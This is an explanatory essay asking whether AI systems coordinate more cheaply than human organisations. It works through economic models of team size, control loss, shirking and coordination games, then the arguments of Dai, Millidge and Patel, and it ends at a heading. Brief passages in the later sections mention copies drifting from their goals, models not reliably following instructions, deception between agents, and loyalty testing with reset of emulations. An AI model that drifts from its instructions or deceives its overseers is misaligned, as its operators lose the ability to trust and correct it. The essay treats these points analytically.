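# Is coordination as hard for AI systems as it is for human organisations?

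## What does it mean for coordination to be a binding constraint?

Coordination is the work of fitting several agents' actions together so that the joint result is good. An agent is anything that acts towards a goal, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. Human organisations spend time on meetings, reports and supervision, and they make mistakes when coordination fails. These burdens tend to grow faster than the headcount. AI developers now have to deal with coordination too, because they have begun to run large language models (programs trained on text that can write, plan and use software tools) in teams that split a job between them. People disagree about whether the human experience carries over to such teams.

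The asymmetry view holds that coordination tightly limits human organisations but limits AI systems loosely or not at all. People have different interests, keep things to themselves and share what they know through slow speech. Copies of one AI model could share a single goal and exchange what they know at machine speed, which would remove most of what stops a firm from growing. Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, expected AI systems to coordinate "at lower cost and greater scale" than people can. The common-limits view attributes the difficulty to the situation rather than to the people in it. However clever they are, agents will clash, wait and duplicate one another's work if they work at the same time, each see only part of the whole and receive messages late. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed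 Systems*, base this view on four properties that AI teams share with computer networks: members have only local information, communicate by messages, work concurrently and can fail. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, argues that AI teams now face an old question in distributed systems, which is how independent processes coordinate when some of them fail.

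### The terms

Coordination can fail even among agents who want exactly the same thing. Suppose two friends agreed to meet at a station with two entrances, and each waited at a different one. Cooperation means acting for a joint benefit when one's own interest may pull the other way. For example, four flatmates may all want a clean kitchen, but each would prefer that someone else cleaned it. Better information would have helped the friends meet, but the flatmates would still each want to leave the cleaning to someone else.

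Real coordination failures often involve both missing information and differing goals. In a reply to the online essay *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, a reader objects that missing information nearly always comes with differing goals and a lack of trust, and that these may be why the information is missing. For example, flatmates who resent one another may stop mentioning that the bin is full.

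Coordination cost is the time, effort and output used up in fitting actions together, including losses from mistakes when they do not fit. Suppose six colleagues exchange messages for forty minutes to choose a restaurant, and one of them still goes to the wrong branch. Both the time spent messaging and the spoilt evening count. If the definition left out mistakes, a team that never talked could appear to have no coordination cost, even though its members would duplicate work. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to work together as small companies, includes this trade-off in its model. Communication takes time away from the task, but it also divides the work, prevents duplication and catches errors, so a moderate amount is best.

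A principal-agent problem is the loss that arises when someone acts on another's behalf with different interests and better information. For example, a mechanic knows whether a car's brakes need replacing and earns more if they do, but the owner doesn't know whether they need replacing. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, gives the example of a pharaoh who wants more land and has to send a general, who may then decide to become pharaoh himself.

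The asymmetry view is mainly about coordination costs that come from differences in values. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) describes a future company whose workers are all AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems able to do most of the work that people do) and are all loyal to its chief executive. Dai argues that such a company would eliminate almost all its internal coordination costs. The costs he lists include principal-agent problems, monitoring, auditing and costly signalling, and he attributes them all to differences in values. His list leaves out mistakes such as two loyal workers waiting at different entrances, which are the main concern of the common-limits view. Some of the apparent disagreement is therefore about which kind of cost accounts for most of the total.

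A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a manager emails ten people separately that a meeting has moved to another room. All ten know the new room, but each may wonder whether the others read the email, and one or two will go to the old room to check. If she announces the change with all ten present, each sees the others hear it. The difference matters whenever the right thing for people to do depends on what they expect others to do.

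A constraint is binding if relaxing it slightly would raise output. In a bakery with four bakers and one oven, a second oven would add a good deal of bread and a fifth baker would add none, so the oven is the binding constraint. With three more ovens, the number of bakers might become the binding constraint instead. In Dai's account of why companies stop growing, the binding constraint is coordination, because the costs of coordinating people rise faster than their number and eventually cancel the savings that come with size. Coordination is a binding constraint for AI systems if making it easier would let them produce noticeably more, rather than leaving them held back by a lack of customers, electricity or computing hardware.

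### A worked example

Let N workers each produce 1 unit a day, and let every pair of workers lose c units a day in keeping in step with each other. N workers form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so net output is

N − cN(N−1)/2.

A newcomer to a team of N adds 1 unit of output and N new pairs, for a net gain of 1 − cN. Hiring therefore raises net output until the team reaches about 1/c. (Treating N as continuous puts the peak at N = 1/c + 1/2.) If c is 0.01, so that each pair uses up one per cent of one worker's output, the best team size is about 100, with a net output of about 50. The 101st worker adds nothing, and each later hire reduces net output.

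| Workers | Pairs | Net output, c = 0.01 | Net output, c = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 37.8 | 49.9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 50.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1.0 | 198.0 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | below zero | 950.1 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | below zero | 5,000.5 |
| 20,000 | 199,990,000 | below zero | 1.0 |

If each link used a hundredth as much output, the best size would rise to about 10,000 and net output to about 5,000. That is a large gain, but the curve has the same shape. At the peak, in both columns, coordination consumes about half of what the workers make.

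The quantity c is the output that a link uses up divided by the output of one worker. Agents that work and communicate a thousand times as fast as people therefore have the same c and the same best organisation size. Speed increases that size only if communication speeds up more than production does. Speed can also reduce it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models groups of people who each work with AI agents, includes coordination work that increases with the agents' throughput, because faster agents produce more material that somebody has to fit together.

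Suppose an operator owns enough hardware to run 1,000 agents. If c is 0.01, it runs about 100 of them and leaves the rest of the hardware idle. More hardware would add nothing, while a slightly lower c would raise output, so coordination is the binding constraint. If c is 0.0001, the operator runs all 1,000 agents and produces 950 units after coordination losses. Hardware for one more agent would add 0.9 units, so hardware now limits the number of agents. Coordination still takes 5 per cent of output, and under a strict reading of the definition any positive c binds a little, because lowering it would raise output. In practice, the size of that gain matters. Reducing c to zero would gain this operator 50 units, about as much as hardware for another 56 agents.

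The example assumes that every pair of workers has to coordinate, that this takes the same effort for each pair, and that the work can be divided without limit. The last assumption leaves out a constraint that is separate from coordination. If half of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, adding workers can at most double its speed, even if coordinating takes no effort.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

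Someone who expects AI systems to coordinate easily may mean any of the following.

1. AI systems pay a lower cost per link.
2. Their coordination costs grow more slowly as their number rises.
3. The constraint does not bind at any size that matters.

A lower cost per link means a smaller c. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 0.008 of a human firm's 0.01 comes from conflicting interests and the other 0.002 from the difficulty of keeping one another informed. Perfectly loyal AI workers who were no better than people at sharing information would bring c down to 0.002, and the best size would rise from about 100 to about 500. This is compatible with the common-limits view. The online essay *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, whose author works on proving software correct, accepts that smarter agents may shrink the constants but argues that they cannot remove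 the bounds. *The Novelty Bottleneck* similarly predicts that better coding agents will lower the coefficient for human effort in AI-assisted work but leave the exponent unchanged.

Slower growth means a lower exponent. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) defines the exponent for messages. Doubling the team doubles the messages if the exponent is 1 and quadruples them if it is 2, as happens when everyone must talk to everyone. If the total coordination overhead for a team of N is aN^k, with k above 1, output peaks at N = (1/(ak))^(1/(k−1)). Small changes in k affect this best size more than large changes in a. With a = 0.005, which nearly matches the first column of the table, the best size is 100 when k is 2. It rises to about 17,800 when k is 1.5, which is larger than the best size after the hundredfold cut in overhead. When k is exactly 1, there is no peak, because every newcomer adds the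 same amount of output.

Organisations can approach that last case by changing who talks to whom. In a reporting tree, where each member deals only with a superior and any direct reports, N workers need N−1 links. At the original loss of 0.01 units per link, a tree of 10,000 workers loses about 100 units and keeps 9,900. Zarov and colleagues make the same comparison using c, the share of an agent's working time that each channel takes. In a group of n agents who all talk to each other, coordination takes c(n−1) of each agent's time, which grows without limit as n increases. In a tree the average is 2c(n−1)/n, which is always below 2c. They add that a tree caps only the average number of links per agent. The total time spent on coordination still grows, messages may have to pass through many agents, and an agent at a hub can have more to handle than it has time for.

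People have long used hierarchies, so the fact that AI systems can form them too doesn't show that the effort of coordinating grows more slowly for AI systems. Showing that requires a reason why they could do the same work with fewer links than people need, or lose less information as it passes through intermediate layers.

Whether the constraint binds at any size that matters depends on the sizes in question, how much output each link uses up, and how fast the number of links grows as agents are added. At c = 0.0001, a team of 100 agents loses about 0.5% of its output, too little for anyone running the team to notice, while a team of 10,000 loses half. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy. If a billion agents really had to coordinate pair by pair, adding agents would keep raising total output only if each link used up no more than about a billionth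 of one agent's output. A reduction that large is hard to believe, so the claim that coordination does not bind at the scale of an economy depends almost entirely on the number of links growing more slowly than the number of pairs.

The common-limits view also has a gap. A proof that no procedure can guarantee agreement under certain conditions establishes that a limit exists, but not how often those conditions arise or how much the limit reduces output when they do. The reduction could be as small as half a percent.

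### Positions in between, and the reverse

Few writers take either extreme position. Millidge argues that an AI able to send a copy of itself where a pharaoh had to send a general would escape the constraint on size entirely, but then describes other limits. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a mind spread over a shell of machinery around a star might need minutes for a single thought, and copies sent to other stars could drift away from their original goals. On this account, coordination becomes far easier but is still limited at astronomical distances. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes a much more immediate limit, a minimum delay and monetary cost for every exchange between agents that must put their reasoning into words. That minimum depends on the channel, and agents that could pass their internal states to one another directly might face a lower one.

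A sceptic might ask why we should expect AI systems to differ at all from human organisations in how well they coordinate, a question raised in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023). One reply is that sufficiently intelligent systems would see what they could gain from coordinating and find ways round the obstacles. That reply relies mostly on the systems' intelligence, so it predicts little about systems that are capable at their tasks but poor at anticipating one another.

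The reverse position is that coordination is harder for AI systems than for people, at least for now. *CooperBench* (2026) uses the term "curse of coordination" for the case in which agents working together do worse than a single agent with the same total workload. The paper starts from the premise that human teamwork depends on social intelligence, which people use to communicate their intentions, work out what others want and negotiate compatible solutions. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* points to people's habit of settling into different roles as a group grows. If the reverse position is right, people in the worked example would have the smaller c, or would need fewer links for the same job. Someone can hold this view of present systems and still accept the asymmetry view as a forecast, because AI systems may get better at working with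 others through training, while people will never be able to copy a worker exactly.

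## Why do human organisations lose efficiency as they grow?

The number c in the worked example combined losses from missing information and losses from differing goals. In real organisations, both kinds of loss tend to grow with headcount.

Organisations put up with these losses because specialists get more done than generalists. A surgeon who operates every day does it better than a doctor who operates twice a year. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, weighed this gain against the cost of combining the specialists' work. In their model, making a product takes a great many tasks, and the n members of a team divide them equally. A bigger team means narrower jobs and more skill at each, so output per member rises with n. The cost of coordination per member rises with n as well. Net output per member is

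B(H, n) − C(n),

where B is output per member, H is the general knowledge available and C is the coordination cost per member. The team has reached its best size when one more member would add as much to C as to B.

Suppose B is the square root of n and C is 0.05n. Net output per member is then 3.75 units in a team of 25, 5 in a team of 100, and zero in a team of 400. If C were half as large, the best team size would rise from 100 to 400, and net output per member at the best size would double to 10. In the earlier example, every worker made one unit whatever the team's size, so coordination used up only the time people spent on it. Here it also keeps people from specialising further, so the loss includes the skills they would have acquired.

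Most paediatricians, for instance, treat all kinds of childhood illness, although each would learn more about one disease by treating nothing else. Becker and Murphy point out that parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so if doctors specialised that narrowly, parents would have to visit several of them to get adequate care. The difficulty arises because parents don't know whom to see, even though nobody is lazy or dishonest.

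More knowledge makes specialising more valuable, so the best team size can grow even if coordination gets no easier. Becker and Murphy estimate that at most 15 per cent of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75 per cent of American physicians when they were writing. An organisation may therefore grow because it has more to gain from size, rather than because coordination has become easier.

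A team in this sense can span many firms, even when it makes something as simple as a pencil. Ronald Coase asked which work a firm should do itself and which it should buy, and Friedrich Hayek showed how prices help strangers use one another's knowledge. Becker and Murphy include in C shirking, mistakes in fitting tasks together, misleading information, and hold-ups, in which an indispensable member demands a larger share. The model assumes only that the total rises with n, so it doesn't show which of these matters most.

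### Control lost between layers

The head of a large firm cannot talk to every worker, so instructions go down through managers and reports come back up the same way. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that the loss of control between levels limits how large a firm can grow. He defined control, written α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. A firm with n levels has n−1 steps between the top and the bottom, so if α is the same at every step, the bottom level carries out α^(n−1) of what the top intended.

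The table shows what this means when every manager has ten subordinates.

| Steps below the top | Workers at the bottom | Kept at 90% a step | Kept at 99% a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 81% | 98% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | 97% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | 96% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | 95% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 53% | 94% |

At 90 per cent, a firm with a million workers gets the useful work of about 530,000. That alone would not stop it from growing, because each new layer still multiplies useful work by nine, but each layer also multiplies the wage bill by ten. Suppose a worker who does exactly what those at the top intend is worth one and a half times his wage, and ignore managers' pay and materials. At 90 per cent, profit is highest with three steps and 1,000 workers, and a firm with four steps loses money. At 99 per cent, profit would keep rising up to 40 steps, which would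 take far more workers than there are people on Earth. Some other limit, such as a lack of customers, would stop the firm long before that. Under these assumptions, raising the figure at each step from 90 to 99 per cent is enough to stop control loss from limiting the firm's size.

Williamson gave two reasons why even a loyal subordinate might carry out only 90 per cent of what the boss wants. The first is that messages get distorted as they pass from person to person, for which he drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes one in which 18 people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous person's drawing, and ended up with a recognisable cat. The second reason is that an executive who is already fully busy can take in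 news from a new department only by giving up detail about the old ones. Williamson held that control loss would occur even if subordinates' objectives were "perfectly consonant" with those of their superiors, and that differing objectives would make it worse. His α therefore covers both honest misunderstanding and deliberate foot-dragging.

A firm can remove levels by giving each manager more subordinates. With five subordinates per manager, 100 workers need four levels, and with ten they need three. But each subordinate then gets less of the manager's time, so more may go wrong at each level.

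The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected that monitoring could correct errors along the chain, in which case organisations could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. Their reply works for a single chain of people, but many managers have other sources of information. A supermarket's head office, for example, can read sales from the tills without asking the area manager. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and claim that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. They support this with a computer simulation rather than the records of actual firms, so their claim is better treated as a conjecture.

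Data on real firms are harder to interpret. In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, which summarises a 2002 thesis, Canbäck noted that no American business at the time of his research had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Walmart and Amazon now each employ more than a million people, so a million was not a fixed limit. Even if it had been, control loss would be only one possible explanation.

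### Adding people to a late project

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system and drew on that experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book of essays on software engineering. He is best known for Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Brooks described a job estimated at 12 person-months, which three people should finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. If only that quarter was underestimated, nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two keep working, which leaves seven person-months of work for five people to do in one month. The project will still be late, and the manager may be tempted to hire again.

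On these numbers alone, the newcomers still help, because the team of five would finish after 4.4 months and the original three would have needed five months. Brooks's law holds here only if enlarging the team creates more than three person-months of work that this count omits. Brooks thought it would create a good deal, because the team has to divide the job five ways instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. The number of pairs who may need to talk also rises from three to ten. Brooks himself called the law an outrageous oversimplification. It is most plausible near the end of a project, when newcomers have little time left to make up for the work lost to training them.

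Everyone in the example may badly want the software finished, but the newcomers lack knowledge that only the busiest people can give them, and being more loyal would not give them that knowledge.

### Shirking

Some losses arise when people know what to do but would rather not do it. Suppose ten partners share their firm's income equally. One of them could bring in £1,000 by working through a weekend, but she values a free weekend at £300. The firm as a whole would gain from the work, but her share would be only £100, so she stays at home. With two partners, her share would be £500 and she would go in.

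Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analysed this kind of free riding. In Border's version of the model for students, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, outsiders can see the team's total output but not each member's effort. Pay can therefore depend only on the total, and the members' shares must add up to it. The partner would make the right choice about every weekend if she kept the whole of any extra pound she earned for the firm. But the same is true of the other nine partners, and the firm cannot give all ten the whole of the same pound.

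Holmstrom's solution is to bring in a principal, such as an owner, who doesn't have to pay out everything the team makes. The owner could pay everyone in full if output reached a target and nobody if it fell short. A member who slacked off would then lose her whole pay instead of a tenth of the missing output. Holmstrom suggested that firms that partly separate ownership from labour therefore have an advantage over partnerships.

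Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that the remedy does not generally work for people who dislike risk. He also described a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when output is low. It can get members to put in the right effort without an outside owner in some cases where other sharing rules fail.

Shirking is also harder to control in larger teams. One idler in a team of four can reduce output by a quarter, which an owner will probably notice. In a team of 100, the same person reduces it by 1 per cent, and output may vary by more than that from week to week. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output. They report that data from the Current Population Survey of American households fit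 this result, but this is only modest support, since large employers differ from small ones in many other ways.

The partner stays at home because she values her weekend more than her share of the income and nobody can pay her according to her effort. She would work if she cared about the firm's income as her own, or if her colleagues could see what she did and pay her for it. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017), which uses professional cycling as its example, covers a harder case. Simple solutions exist when shirking is the only problem, but riders also have private information about how fit they are on the day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his managers once had the team support an unwell contender for the overall title on a day when Cavendish himself was strong.

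### Large groups with nothing to quarrel about

van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran experiments in which the best outcome for each participant was also the best for everyone else. Participants each chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking. In dollars, each earned

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

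Each member earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another member chose 1 earned only $0.10. A joint report is similar, since nobody can submit it until the slowest author has finished.

In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Pairs who stayed together did much better, and 12 of 14 reached 7. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes a further test that makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation. When the experimenters stopped charging people for choosing high numbers, 96 per cent of the participants in the large groups chose 7 by the fifth round. Within five rounds of the charge coming back, 84 per cent of them had gone down to 1.

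Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) collects results from several experiments with games of this kind. The table gives the lowest choice in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
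| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Size matters so much because the chance that everyone else chooses 7 falls quickly as the group grows. If you expect each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 earns more on average only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. If you think each person is 95 per cent likely to do so, that chance is 95 per cent in a pair but only 46 per cent in a group of 16. In the larger group you would therefore be wise to choose 1, even though you trust each person to choose 7.

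Weber tested whether a group could avoid this by starting small. In all five groups that began with 12 members, the lowest choice fell to 1. Nine other groups began with two players and added newcomers, nearly always one at a time, who had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. After reaching 12 members, five of these groups still had a lowest choice of 3 or more for at least two rounds, and three of the five had a lowest choice of 7. In three further sessions, newcomers did not see the history, and the lowest choice fell to 1 by the time each group had eight members. The evidence is only suggestive because there were so few sessions. Counting each session once, a difference as large as the one between the informed groups and those that began with 12 members would arise by chance about one time in ten.

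The game is also unusually harsh, because one cautious person spoils the result for everyone. In related experiments that Crawford describes, pay depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest, and groups of nine settled near where they had started rather than falling to the lowest choice. Large groups have also reached the best outcome when participants could choose whom to interact with, because those who chose high numbers excluded those who chose low ones. Real organisations can often exclude people too, or can arrange work so that one slow person delays only a few others.

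The participants agreed about the best outcome, but each still cared about his own earnings. Suppose all 16 cared only about the group's total. Moving from 1 to 7 would then gain the group $18.60 if the other 15 had all chosen 7, and lose it 60 cents if any of them had chosen 1. Choosing 7 would be worth the risk if the chance that all the others had chosen it was greater than one in 32, so a member who thought each colleague only 80 per cent likely to choose 7 should still choose it. A fully shared goal would therefore make failure much less likely. Failure would still be possible, because members who expected everyone else to choose 1 would also expect to lose the group money by choosing 7.

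### Conflicting interests or scattered information?

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai attributes almost all of a company's internal coordination costs to differences in values. John Wentworth gives the opposite answer in *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*. He sees the obstacles as finding the right people, having a channel to reach them and sharing a language with them, and he gives examples in which people would gladly have worked together. A car dealership's marketing department advertises particular cars, but the sales staff don't know which ones when customers ring up. During the American invasion of Grenada, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an officer who wanted to reach the other force had to find a payphone.

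One way to test the two claims is to ask what would happen to each loss if everyone had the same goal, and then if everyone had the information they needed.

| Loss | Everyone has the same goal | Everyone has the information they need |
|---|---|---|
| Shirking | Disappears | Disappears, because pay can follow effort |
| Hold-ups | Disappear | Can remain, unless a contract prevents them |
| Control lost between layers | Shrinks | Shrinks |
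| Newcomers on a late project | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| Large groups choosing 1 | Becomes less likely | Disappears, if each knows that the others will choose 7 |

Shirking disappears in both columns because it occurs only when there is a conflict and effort is hidden. The same is true of several items on Dai's list, including the "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer a low price for all, and owners of good cars decline to sell. The trade would go ahead if the seller cared about the buyer, or if the buyer could see the state of the engine.

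The shares of the loss attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100 per cent, because some losses occur only when both causes are present. Suppose a firm loses 100 units a year to poor coordination. Of these, 60 require both conflicting goals and missing information, 25 come from conflicting goals alone, and 15 come from missing information alone. Giving everyone the same goal would save 85 units, and giving everyone the information they needed would save 75. Dai and Wentworth could then both be right that their own cause accounts for most of the loss. For AI copies with a single goal, the relevant figure would be the 15 units lost to missing information alone.

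Dai's claim goes too far in one respect. His list includes "suboptimal Nash equilibria in general", which are bad situations that nobody can improve by changing only their own choice. A group in which everyone chooses 1 would still be in such a situation if every member cared only about the group's total. Shared values would also not remove the delays that Brooks attributes to adding newcomers.

Wentworth's "usually" has weak support too. He expects information problems to become more common as people specialise and deal with more strangers, but he doesn't base his claim on a count of actual failures. When a reader suggested that distrust was often behind the missing information, he replied that most real problems would be solved if the right two or three people spent a day talking in a room. That would probably work for the car dealership, but it would do little for the ten partners, who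 already understand why nobody works weekends. He also sets aside problems that a dictator could solve by announcement, such as where to meet in New York, because he considers them easier than most real ones. The number game looks like one of these, yet Weber notes that large groups find it difficult even when they can communicate.

Wentworth accepts that trust and information may decline for the same reason. People in a large organisation deal with more colleagues and see each one less often, so they have less reason to keep promises and less time to explain themselves. Both problems then grow with headcount, so it is hard to tell from a firm's size alone which one is slowing it down.

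When members of a group have unusually close interests, they seem to be able to specialise more, though communication can still be difficult. Becker and Murphy note that traditional families divide work extensively, and attribute this partly to relatives caring about one another and so shirking less. Honeybees also divide labour extensively, but how far they do so depends on the layout of the colony and on how hard it is to communicate where food is. Neither a family nor a hive does the work of a large firm, so they are a poor guide to how hard communication would be in one.

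## Why might AI systems coordinate more cheaply than people?

Giving every worker the same goal would remove only some of these losses, so writers who hold the asymmetry view usually also point to abilities that people lack. An operator might copy a trained AI worker, pool what the copies learn, let them share thoughts without words, and have them inspect one another's reasoning. AI systems already have some of these abilities, while others are speculative.

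### Workers who want the same thing

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai expects a company of loyal AI workers to escape costs that include supervision, signalling, trades that fall through because one side knows something the other doesn't, and the office politics described in *Moral Mazes*, a study of corporate managers.

In the discussion under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai used the example of a monopolist to explain the lost trades. Suppose a firm makes a component for £1, and five other firms would pay up to £10, £8, £6, £4 and £2 for one. The seller can't find out what each would pay by asking, because they would all name a low figure. Its most profitable single price is £6, which earns a profit of £15 from three sales. The other two firms go without, although both value the component at more than it costs to make, so the six firms together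 miss £4 of possible gains. If all six firms were part of one company of loyal AI workers, the buyers would answer honestly and the seller would supply all five.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made a large part of this argument, more cautiously, in his book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that an AI system might avoid some of the inefficiencies that come with size, because its parts need not have preferences of their own. It would also have no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach or bribe.

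Developers can already run thousands of copies of a model with the same weights, and so with the same tendencies, but these copies don't necessarily share a goal. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy to negotiate for them, each copy will try to get a good price for its own client. Giving every copy the same instructions comes closer to Dai's company, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model will follow its instructions in every situation.

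Copies that start out loyal might also change as they work. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way to limit this in emulations, which are software copies of human brains. An operator could check a saved emulation's loyalty with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of its software, then copy it. Each copy would work for a limited time before the operator deleted it and started a fresh one from the same saved state. Language models already allow something similar, because an operator can end a session and start another with the same weights. But the new session won't include what the model learned in the old one unless somebody saved it.

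The saving also depends on a company using copies of one system. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, has proposed building AI as a collection of services, each designed for a particular task. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Dai that such services would probably have principal-agent problems with one another. Dai agreed and expected competition to favour general systems for that reason.

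### Copying a trained worker

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company staffed entirely by AGIs. He says he is 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

Copying would reduce the cost of hiring and training. A firm can't hire a second engineer with the same skills and memories as its best one, but it could make as many copies of an AI engineer as it had hardware to run. It could also copy a whole team whose members already worked well together. If the two newcomers in Brooks's example had been copies of someone already on the project, they would have needed no training, and the team of five would have done the remaining nine person-months of work in 1.8 months. The project would have ended after 3.8 months instead of 4.4, slightly ahead of the original deadline. This estimate leaves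 out the effort of dividing the work among five workers.

Operators can already copy a working AI system by starting another instance of the model and giving it the same context, so both have the same skills and information. The AI workers in Patel's firm would also need the judgement and unwritten knowledge of the best human engineers. The ability to copy AI systems does not settle whether they will acquire that judgement and knowledge.

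Patel expects copying to change management even more. The head of Google can't personally oversee some 200,000 employees, so about 30,000 middle managers do it for him. An AI chief executive could replace them with copies of itself, which could review every change to the company's code and answer every customer. In Williamson's terms, less of the chief executive's intent would be lost at each level of management, because each manager would understand an instruction much as its author did. But the copies wouldn't know what the chief executive had learned since they were made, so new information would still have to be passed up and down the company.

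Millidge uses his example of the pharaoh and the general to explain why no empire has covered the world. Taxes from conquered land can pay for more troops, who can conquer more land, but officials keep the money for themselves and information fails to reach the ruler. He expects copying to remove these obstacles, as well as the problem of disloyal generals. Millidge offers this as an illustration and doesn't compare it with other explanations, such as disease, difficult terrain and strong neighbours, which copying would do less to overcome.

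Loyal managers would not solve every conflict in a firm, either. Patel expects the principal-agent problem between managers and shareholders to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the company and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

### Pooling what the copies learn

A copy begins to differ from the original as soon as it does different work, but Patel expects a central AI to keep absorbing what its copies learn, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. He compares this to Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. A human chief executive has to rely on filtered reports, and people may need years or decades to teach others what they know. If sharing knowledge this way worked as Patel hopes, one copy could learn to handle a difficult customer in the morning and the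 others could do it by the afternoon.

Developers already combine what different copies have learned, though slowly, by training new models on records of earlier models' work. Between training runs, most models in use keep the same weights, so a copy passes on what it has learned by writing it down. Other copies can read these notes immediately, but only as many as fit in their context. A short summary may often be enough, because much of what a worker learns on a job is who the customers are and what they want. Nobody has shown that one model can keep absorbing the lessons of a million copies without losing some of what it learned earlier.

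Millidge points out that people can already merge models by combining their weights, which nobody can do with two brains. But the merged model may be worse at some tasks than the models that went into it. Robin Hanson, an economist who writes about emulations, raised this difficulty in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). Once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into a single mind with all their adaptations. An operator can avoid merging by repeatedly copying one saved version, but the version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

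Dai accepts that emulations would face a choice between shared values and specialised skills. He thinks copies of an AGI could specialise and probably keep the same values, because a developer could train them for different jobs instead of choosing a different person to emulate for each one. Specialised copies would still have to share what they learned, which may be harder when their skills differ.

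### Passing on thoughts without words

People have to compress what they know into speech, and listeners have to work out what they meant. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with those, so one copy could in principle send the numbers directly to another. Millidge compares this to telepathy and expects AI systems to be capable of it by default. Patel expects it to end nearly all miscommunication, which would let a message pass through a long chain of agents with little distortion.

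Direct exchange is easiest to imagine between identical copies, because the same numbers should have the same effect in each. Patel describes lossless exchange with an exact copy, but he also expects firms to use highly specialised versions of their best AI workers. If those versions had different weights, one might not be able to use another's numbers without translation. A firm might then have to choose between lossless exchange and specialised workers, or accept some loss in each.

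In a footnote, Patel gives a reason for keeping something like words. Having to compress a thought forces the sender to pick out what matters. If an engineer sent a colleague everything she had thought about that week, he would receive it all without error but would have to search through it for the one change that affected his own work.

Teams of AI agents in 2026 still mostly exchange text and files. They can write and read these far faster than people, but a hurried or ambiguous note can still mislead the agent that reads it. The idea that wordless exchange would remove such misunderstandings is a forecast that Patel and Millidge don't support with experiments.

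### Inspecting one another's reasoning

Millidge thinks that AI systems could read one another's source code and internal states, whereas people who suspect a colleague of lying can only watch her behaviour and her face. This might make deception practically impossible, and it would make shirking harder because nobody could hide a lack of effort. Millidge also expects AI systems to have longer memories than people, who may forget that somebody cheated them years ago. Agents would have more reason to keep their promises if every broken one stayed on record.

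*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* doubts that AI systems could work out one another's intentions from source code, and compares this to people trying to coordinate by looking at one another's MRI scans. A network's weights contain everything that determines its behaviour, but not in a form that shows what it will do. An AI system could instead run a copy of its counterpart in a sealed test environment, but the author expects AI systems to find such environments as hard to build as people do.

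Researchers can read part of what happens inside a model, though not reliably enough to certify that the model is honest. But operators can already record everything an agent writes and every tool it uses, whereas an employer who tried to do the same with a person would miss most of what that person said and did.

### Would unified minds need markets?

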